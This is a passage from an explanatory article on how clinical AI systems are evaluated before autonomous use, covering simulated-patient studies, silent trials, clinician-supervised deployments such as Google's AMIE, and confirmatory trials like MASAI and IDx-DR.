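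A subtler error is choosing cases with hindsight. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for connecting models to hospital records, warns against excluding patients because of facts that emerged only after the AI would have made its prediction. If researchers drop everyone whose diagnosis stayed uncertain, for example, the test leaves out many of the hardest patients. The AI will still have to handle these patients in the clinic, because no one can identify them in advance.

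*AI as an intervention* recommends causal off-policy evaluation, a way to use old records to evaluate an AI that chooses treatment. Researchers look for patients whose clinicians happened to choose what the AI would have chosen, and give more weight to choices that clinicians rarely made. This can work for a single decision but becomes impractical over a long course of treatment. If the AI and the clinician agree on half of all doses, and each agreement is independent of the others, only about one patient in 1,000 will have received the AI's choice ten times in a row.

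*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered eye-imaging products in Europe, Australia and America. For several of them, including OphtAI and MONA DR, it found only retrospective studies, which use stored cases.

### Simulated patients

A stored case also gives the AI the results of an interview that a clinician has already conducted, and that interview provides much of the information needed for a diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

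To test whether an AI can conduct the interview itself, researchers need someone to play the patient. Trained actors learn a case and reveal details only when asked, so researchers can present the same case to the AI and to doctors, then score each one's questions, diagnosis and advice. But an actor who has studied the illness from a script will probably describe it more clearly than a frightened person who doesn't know which symptoms matter. It is a harder test to have ordinary people read a written scenario and describe it in their own words.

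*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports such a test with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed which of five options was right, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

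The researchers randomly assigned 997 participants to use one of three language models and 301 to a control group. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it. Separately, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

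| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 |
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model chose the right course of action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and did about equally well at choosing the course of action. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

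The table shows two separate drops in performance. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% when talking to people. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The participant later added more symptoms in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

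The second loss, from about 69% to below 35%, happened between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones.

An autonomous system would avoid part of the second loss, because it makes the decision itself instead of having the patient choose from a list, but the first loss would remain. Even with all the facts, these models chose the wrong course of action in almost half of cases, so letting them decide would not have made them safe.

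The study is limited because its participants were not ill. Real patients can notice symptoms that a script leaves out, although pain and fear may make them worse at explaining their symptoms. Much stronger models have also replaced the three tested in the study.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models in place of the human participants, a cheap method that developers often use. These simulated users chose the right action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human results. Their scores weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing an action, and did not predict which ones people would find hard when naming conditions. A developer who tests only with simulated users could therefore fix the wrong problems.

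### Newer models and better interviews

Newer products still make serious errors in emergencies. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases under 16 conditions each, producing 960 responses. It under-triaged 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, according to Digital Health Insights, and sometimes described the danger correctly while advising the patient to wait a day or two. Testers of an autonomous system should score its action above all, because a patient wrongly told to wait can miss urgent care even when the explanation is good.

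The advice on borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the text included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. Ranji points out in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the advice was more accurate when the case included vital signs or laboratory results. People typing at home often don't have either of these.

The most encouraging evidence concerns the first of Bean's two losses. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. Accuracy was 77.5% with a fixed or flexible set of standard medical questions and 72.1% when the AI chose its own, a difference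 that could easily be due to chance. The versions differed in their instructions, so the improvement came from better interviewing and did not require a newer model.

These participants described real symptoms and saw the AI's suggestions, so the study went further than a simulation, but the researchers did not send the results to anyone's doctor. For 517 participants, clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. The AI's lists were more likely to include the correct diagnosis, though the comparison somewhat favours the AI because the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

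The study does not show that Bean's gap has closed. Breda and colleagues counted a list as correct if the diagnosis appeared anywhere in the top five, and they did not test what users concluded from the list. They also relied on self-reported diagnoses, which only 1,228 participants (about 9%) provided.

Hua and colleagues found that many 2026 models still don't interview patients unless told to. They wrote four cases that sound harmless at first and become worrying as the patient says more. In one, a vomiting patient suspects food poisoning, then later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which suggests a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Without special instructions, the three models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 first replies. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to none, but only one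 of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. The results suggest that it is easier to make a model ask questions than to make it ask the right ones, but four invented cases, each run once per model and condition, cannot give a reliable error rate.

In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), human reviewers examined 943 simulated consultations that had ended in a wrong answer from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini-2.5-Flash. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive. In another 40%, it had enough information but hedged or recommended general tests instead of committing to a diagnosis. An autonomous system that hedged this often would refer many patients back to doctors unnecessarily.

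User satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two structured ones that helped them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the structured versions more often felt prepared, and clinicians rated their conversations more comprehensive. But feeling prepared for an appointment is a modest goal, and patients may not notice bad medical advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

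A more direct test of Bean's result is planned in China. According to the registry entry, Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, researchers will compare people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone, and with doctors.

### Silent deployment

Silent deployment tests the AI on the real patients of a particular clinic. *DEPLOYR* describes how this works in a hospital's electronic records. The software starts at a set time of day or in response to an event, such as a doctor ordering a test. It collects the data available at that moment, runs the model and stores the prediction where the treating staff will not see it. Researchers score the prediction once the patient's diagnosis or outcome is known.

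A live run tests the data connections as well as the model. An archive may list a laboratory result under the time the nurse took the blood, even though the result reached the record much later, so only a live run shows whether the AI would have had it in time.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (July 2026) describes what US ethics boards require at this stage. Silent studies usually qualify for a quicker review, but the board must determine whether the software is a medical device, and researchers must check for bias across patient groups. Before moving to the next stage, researchers must also document how the system handles difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants.

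*The silent trial* describes a model built to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had an obstruction. Its AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to one without. The AUC fell from 0.90 on past cases to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance.

The infants in the silent trial differed in age from those in the original data, and the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format had also changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. They needed to test the repaired model on new patients because a model adjusted to fit one set of infants will look better on that set. If the hospital had gone straight from the retrospective result to clinical use, the first families would have received essentially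 random predictions.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* also describes a study by Schinkel and colleagues, who monitored a model in real time without showing its output to clinicians. They found that its performance remained stable as conditions changed.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to run silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, present them as a way for each hospital to gather local evidence of performance, equity and safety. But a 2026 review of such trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues found wide variation in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Knowing that a product "passed a silent trial" is therefore of little use without details of the trial.

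The length of a trial should depend on how many important cases it includes. Suppose a clinic sees 200 patients a week and one in 500 has the emergency that the AI must not miss. A month will probably include one or two such patients, and a year about 21. The trial also has to cover seasonal illnesses and allow time for the true diagnoses to become known. If the developer changes the model during the trial, the count starts again for the new version.

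Keeping the output hidden can be difficult. At SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, a clinician named Rickard oversaw a hydronephrosis model during its silent phase and learned to anticipate its answers. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%, and the research team attributed her improved reading of ultrasounds to the model (SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*). One clinician's record cannot rule out other causes, but if the team is right, the model was affecting care while it was supposed to be silent, and any later comparison with care without AI would understate its effect. A hospital can reduce this problem by having people who don't treat the same kind of patient score the outputs.

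### When the hidden output suggests danger

Silent trials raise an ethical problem when the AI flags a patient whom the doctors are about to send home. The patient could die if the AI is right and nobody tells the doctors, but a false alarm could lead to needless tests or distract staff from someone sicker. Hospitals cannot simply act on every alarm, because a model in a silent trial may be no better than chance, as the hydronephrosis model was when its AUC was 0.50.

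Whether a warning should stay hidden during testing depends a lot on whether someone can quickly check it. If the AI flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray, a radiologist who is not treating the patient can look at the same image and call the ward if the lung has collapsed. The call then rests on the radiologist's judgement. A bare statement that a patient has a 30% risk of dying can't be checked this way, so there is a stronger case for hiding it until the model has been shown to be reliable.

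Before the trial begins, the research team should write a protocol that lists which findings trigger a check and who will be available to do it. The team should save the AI's original output before anyone intervenes, and report separately on patients for whom someone did, because their care was no longer independent of the AI. Some teams may prefer to open the outputs only after treatment has ended. This protects the measurement and spares staff from having to decide whether to act on a warning, but it means deliberately forgoing warnings that might have helped someone. An ethics board should explicitly approve that choice.

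### What silence cannot reveal

A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the AI. Patients may ignore its advice, and staff may trust it too much or dismiss it after a few false alarms. The next SickKids trial tests how clinicians respond while limiting the risk. A clinician writes a plan, sees the model's prediction and may revise the plan. A senior clinician, who does not know whether the plan changed, then makes the final decision (Syfrah).

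Silent trials also don't test the hand-off to a doctor, which an autonomous system must start when it recognises that a case is beyond its ability. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that AI is much worse at recognising when it needs help than at solving hard diagnostic problems. A silent trial can measure how often the AI would have escalated a case, but not whether a busy doctor would have read the message and understood what to do.

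Once the AI's decisions take effect, they change the outcomes that researchers use to score it. If the AI predicts that a patient will deteriorate and early treatment prevents the decline, the prediction looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes work by Kim and colleagues showing that a successful model can appear to get worse for this reason.

The problem is greater for closed-loop systems, because a silent controller's recommended doses don't affect the patient's later readings. Suppose it recommends one unit of insulin too many every hour. The nurses give the correct dose each time, so the patient's blood sugar stays normal and the log shows only a series of small disagreements. If the controller had set the doses, the extra insulin would have built up overnight and could have caused a dangerous fall in blood sugar.

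## First use with patients under clinician supervision

When silent testing has gone well, researchers can let a small group of consenting patients use the AI while a clinician watches it or approves its decisions. Researchers can then see for the first time how patients respond to the AI and whether doctors read what it writes. These studies are usually too small to show that the AI improves patients' health or to measure how often it makes rare, dangerous mistakes.

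### How an early live study works

Researchers first decide who may take part, and they usually exclude the patients for whom an error would be most dangerous. This protects those patients, but the results don't apply to them. Before joining, patients should know that they will be dealing with software, who is supervising it, and that they can refuse or leave without losing care.

The clinician can supervise live or check the AI's work soon afterwards. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements already in use. A doctor must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the telehealth company Alan Health, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor every response from Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate. Closer supervision prevents more harm but takes more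 staff time, and few clinics would have enough staff to watch every conversation once a study ends.

Before the first patient arrives, the study team writes rules for when to interrupt the AI, so that supervisors don't have to invent them under pressure. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the supervisor had to stop the conversation if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused the patient significant distress, the supervisor saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.

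The team also needs to record smaller corrections, including overrides, in which the clinician replaces the AI's decision, and near misses, in which someone catches an error before it does harm. A study that counts only complete stops can look perfect even if supervisors repeatedly fixed the AI's work.

Larger trials often have an independent safety committee, which reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. Its members should have no stake in the product. As a simpler check, Brodeur's team paused recruitment after ten patients while study staff at the hospital read all the transcripts, then continued without changing the protocol. A planned pause limits how many patients a fault can affect, but staff running a study may be more reluctant than outsiders to end it.

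### The DECIDE-AI guideline

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting studies at this stage. Vasey and colleagues developed it through a consensus process with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. It covers whether the AI is useful and safe in the clinic, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need.

The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten that apply to clinical studies generally. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the items, which include identifying the study as an early evaluation, describing current practice for the condition, and explaining who will use the AI and where it fits into care. The larger trials that follow have separate guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the final report. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in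 Precision Radiotherapy* recommends documenting from the start how clinicians review and override an AI, without waiting until its accuracy is established.

DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark, so a study can follow every item and still find that the AI is unsafe. It is also meant for decision-support systems, whose output normally goes to a clinician. When an AI talks directly to patients, researchers should also report what the patients understood and did.

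### When a deployment counts as research

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that tests a chatbot to publish the results is therefore doing research, and normally needs approval from an ethics board and consent from patients. If the hospital audits the same chatbot only to improve its own service, it may need neither. The definition depends on the purpose of the work, so the requirements can differ even when patients face the same risk. Separate FDA rules usually require ethics review when a study tests the safety or effectiveness of an unauthorised medical device.

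The boundary is also unclear in the United Kingdom. In September 2026 the Health Research Authority (HRA) said it had asked the national commission on AI regulation to clarify when AI-related activities count as research. Its chief executive, Matt Westmore, described "increasingly blurred boundaries between research, innovation and clinical care". Staged authorisation will probably blur them further, since it uses routine care to produce the evidence for the next stage. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether an AI is safe for its patients has good reason to consult an ethics board, whether or not it calls the project research.

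### AMIE with a doctor's review afterwards

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In early simulations, it did as well as or better than primary care doctors. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to treatment over several visits, again with simulated patients.

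Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that must leave all individual medical advice to a doctor. One language model takes the patient's history, asks questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and gives the patient a summary to correct. A second component checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if necessary. A third writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The doctor can edit both, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

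Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, g-AMIE, an early-career primary care doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant separately interviewed the patient. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate panel of doctors scored the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
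|---|---|---|---|
| Interview gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-ranked diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Panel rated the overall result after review favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison probably understates what the human interviewers can do, because they had no training in this unusual way of working and doctors normally discuss possible diagnoses during an interview.

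The 93.3% acceptance rate overstates how well the review worked. The panel approved of the reviewing doctor's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and its main objection was that the doctor had not edited the notes properly. The edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13.

Some of those edits may have had other purposes. Doctors often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the panel may have valued that detail. The reviewers could also catch mistakes. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out pain in the upper right abdomen and so described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewing doctors consistently corrected invented or misremembered details of this kind.

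Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. But the doctors found the work demanding, and in interviews they said they wanted easier ways to contact the patient or escalate the case.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues then tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. The hospital's ethics committee approved the study, and the team registered its plan in advance. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment talked to AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

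Seven internal-medicine doctors took turns supervising. The supervisor watched the patient's shared screen on a video call with their camera off, and spoke to the patient immediately afterwards to correct any errors. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) compares this arrangement to the close supervision of trainee doctors.

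The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 114 patients signed the consent form and started a conversation with AMIE. Seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the protocol, five because the system failed, and two because they were ineligible. Of the 100 who finished, 98 went on to their appointments. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Patients also had to speak English as their primary language and have a computer, not just a phone. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

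No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but supervisors added or corrected information three times. In the first case, the supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency. In the second, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two cases matter most for autonomy, because nobody would have supplied the missing questions or advice if AMIE had been working alone.

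*The Lancet* published the study on October 8, 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Reports on the journal version give a higher count of corrections. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one invented statement and five conversations in which supervisors added clinical information, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six corrections in total. One doctor rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had made the patient anxious by listing cancer as a possibility.

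Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output decided on a final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE's first-ranked diagnosis matched it exactly or very closely in 55 of 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 73 cases (75%) and its top seven in 88 (90%). A long list can help a doctor prepare for a visit, but an autonomous system has to choose what to do next. If AMIE had treated everyone for its first-ranked diagnosis, it would have treated 43 of the 98 for the wrong condition, although a well-designed system would order tests in many of those cases.

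These figures may also somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. No test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 cases, and many of those diagnoses rested only on the judgement of the doctor who saw the patient. That doctor could have read AMIE's list first and been influenced by it. In the 46 cases confirmed by a test, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in diagnostic quality or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. With only 98 patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The comparison was also unequal, because the doctors could examine patients, consult their records and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only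 the conversation.

AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on, but its more confident diagnoses were no more likely to be right. An autonomous version that escalated only low-confidence cases would therefore miss many errors. The team also switched AMIE to a smaller, faster language model after 50 conversations because replies had become slow, so the results combine two versions of the system.

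In 44 cases, doctors read AMIE's output and completed a survey, and in 33 of these they said it helped them prepare. In another 16 surveyed cases, the doctor had not had time to read it. Patients' attitudes towards AI became more positive after they used AMIE, but they knew a doctor was watching, and most people strongly opposed to AI had probably declined to take part.

The study shows that a closely supervised AI can interview this group of patients without obvious problems. Even zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. No participant needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises an emergency in a real patient. According to Hits Radio, the researchers conclude that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work, and Google plans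 larger studies with a comparison group.

### Other studies with real patients

A much larger trial in China did have a comparison group. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and gives the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients at two health centres to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. They analysed results for 2,069 patients.

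The average consultation lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA without staff help and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used PreA. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the specialist, and specialists thought care was better coordinated. Staff help made no measurable difference, which the researchers take as confirmation that PreA can operate autonomously. Their conclusion applies only to the interview, because a specialist still saw every patient and made the decisions.

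The comparison also made it easy for PreA to look useful. According to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have been more helpful. Comparing PreA with histories taken by nurses would be a harder test. The main outcomes were time, coordination and communication, but a shorter consultation is an improvement only if the specialist still reaches the right diagnosis.

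Studies of this kind remain uncommon. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* searched the literature up to August 2026 and found that earlier reviews consistently identified a lack of evidence from chatbots after release. The closest evaluations it found took place under a doctor's supervision.

### Why supervised results can mislead

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. It tends to grow as the machine becomes more reliable, because a supervisor who has approved 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

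In a randomised study described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal-medicine doctors rated advice equally highly whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist, and followed it at nearly the same rate. This suggests that doctors won't necessarily be more careful just because they know a recommendation came from software. It doesn't by itself show automation bias, since following good advice is sensible.

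Supervision can make an AI look safer than it is in two ways. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. If an attentive supervisor corrects 40 of those errors, ten reach patients, and the clinic's records show an error rate of 1%, although the AI alone would have had a rate of 5%. If a careless supervisor corrects only five, 45 errors reach patients, but the agreement rate, the share of decisions that the supervisor accepts, is 99.5%. A high agreement rate can therefore mean either that the AI is accurate or that the supervisor is not checking it carefully.

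Supervision can also make the AI seem less accurate than it is. If a supervisor changes a correct answer to a wrong one, anyone who counts overrides as AI errors will count the correct answer as a mistake. Some of the edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses would have been misread in this way.

Researchers can separate these effects by saving the AI's original answer and asking independent experts to score it and the supervisor's final version without knowing which is which. They can measure how well supervisors catch errors by adding simulated cases with known mistakes to the supervisor's queue. The time supervisors spend on each case also shows whether they had time to read the notes.

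### Whether a doctor's review makes results worse

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that having doctors review AI's work will soon harm patients in some areas of medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their reasoning. They say AI already outperforms doctors at several tasks, including taking histories and making diagnoses. Once AI is consistently better at a task, a doctor who checks its work will overrule more right answers than wrong ones. They conclude that autonomous AI could be the best option in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

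The evidence cited for the first step includes an earlier AMIE study in which doctors judged 159 simulated consultations. They rated AMIE's questions about the patient's complaint favourably in 97% of cases, against 50% for human doctors. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while doctors did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, and at lower cost. At Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, an AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for doctors, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

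The second step rests mainly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. Two causes have been suggested. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after learning it is more accurate than they are, and experts do so most. Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise, as has already happened to some who use AI during colonoscopies.

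The edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses fit this argument, and a hospital should not assume that a doctor's signature makes an AI's decision safer. But the evidence that AI is better comes mostly from simulations, as the essay acknowledges. The doctors in the Microsoft study worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes the setting as a controlled simulation. Two of the essay's authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

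Average accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and two of them could kill the patient. A reviewing doctor catches those two but introduces 20 minor mistakes, such as ordering an unnecessary blood test. The total rises from 50 mistakes to 68, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.2%. If a study reported only average accuracy, the review would appear to have failed, even though most patients would prefer the reviewed system.

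Serious errors may not be rare in current models. In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) describe NOHARM, a test based on 100 clinical cases and the judgements of 29 doctors. The share of responses that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5, the best model, to 24.5% for the worst. These are potential harms in a test, and doctors make dangerous mistakes too, so the figures alone don't show that a doctor's review would help.

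The most important question about review is whether doctors catch the dangerous errors, and the AMIE studies are too small to answer it. Future studies should count severe errors separately from minor ones, both before and after review. Review is worth keeping if doctors catch most of the severe errors, even if it lowers average accuracy. But if they miss those errors and also change correct answers to wrong ones, requiring approval for every case takes up their time and makes care worse.

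## Trials of image-reading AI that reports on its own

A trial of an autonomous system has to test the software's own answers, without a clinician's corrections, on patients like those it will serve. The best-documented systems read retinal photographs, chest X-rays and mammograms.

### How a confirmatory trial works

A confirmatory trial tests a finished product against a target that its developers fixed beforehand. In the usual design for a diagnostic system, every participant gets both the AI's test and the reference standard. Researchers count how often the two agree, so they don't need a control group to measure accuracy.

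Researchers should enrol all eligible patients in the order they arrive (consecutive enrolment). If staff choose whom to invite, they may pick people with obvious disease and people in perfect health, and almost any system can tell those apart. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes an English evaluation of EyeArt, a system that reads retinal images, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes. EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.7% for eye disease that needed referral.

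The people taking the pictures should have the same training and equipment as those who will take them after release. A Swiss study's title reports that *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, so a trial on one manufacturer's machine may not predict results on another's. As in a retrospective test, the developers must lock the software before the trial starts.

The experts who set the reference standard should not see the AI's output, and ideally they should have better information than the AI. If they grade the same blurry photograph, they may miss the same disease, and the AI's mistake will count as a correct answer.

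Trials also need a rule for counting images the AI cannot read. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and the AI finds it in 85, misses it in five and cannot read the images of the other ten. A study that excludes the unreadable images will report a sensitivity of 94%, although the AI found the disease in only 85% of the patients. The difference matters less if the clinic refers everyone with an unreadable image to a specialist, because those ten patients will still be seen, but this gives the specialist more work.

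Two checklists help readers see whether a study did these things, although, like DECIDE-AI, neither sets a pass mark. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It asks researchers to describe where their data came from, which AI they tested and how, and whether it performed differently across groups of patients. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers randomised trials. Researchers must state the version of the AI, explain how they handled poor-quality inputs, describe how people interacted with the software and report any analysis of the AI's errors.

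### Randomised trials and non-inferiority margins

An accuracy trial may be enough when doctors already know how to act on a correct diagnosis. A randomised trial is needed to measure what happens to patients afterwards, such as whether more get treated or fewer develop advanced cancer. Those outcomes depend on everything that follows the AI's report, so researchers have to compare patients who had the AI with similar patients who did not.

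The AI does not always have to be better than doctors. A hospital short of radiologists may only want to know that the AI does not make care unacceptably worse. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers therefore decide in advance how much worse the AI's results can be, which is called the margin. The AI passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in results lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

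Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. According to The ASCO Post, AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if this rate was no more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true difference somewhere between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. Since 18% is within the margin, AI-supported screening was non-inferior, but the trial did not prove that it was better.

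The choice of margin is partly a moral judgement. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a 20% margin allows up to 3.5 extra per 10,000. Screening programmes might accept that for shorter waits, but they should say so before they see the results.

Every examination in MASAI was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial also did not test autonomous AI. Its lead author, Jessie Gommers, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

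### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, reads retinal images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Abramoff and colleagues recall that its developers had no earlier approval to guide them. Its trial is now old and tested only one version of one product, but it is still a useful example because it followed most of the rules for a confirmatory study.

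*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. The system was designed to detect "more than mild" retinopathy, the point at which guidelines recommend that an eye specialist evaluate the patient.

Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If a picture failed the software's quality check, the software prompted the operator to try again and, after three failures, to widen the patient's pupils with eye drops. About 24% of participants needed the drops.

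A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures of each participant's eyes with a different camera. These covered more than twice as much of the retina, in three dimensions. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the AI's answers. IDx, which made the system, paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from the images and results until the end.

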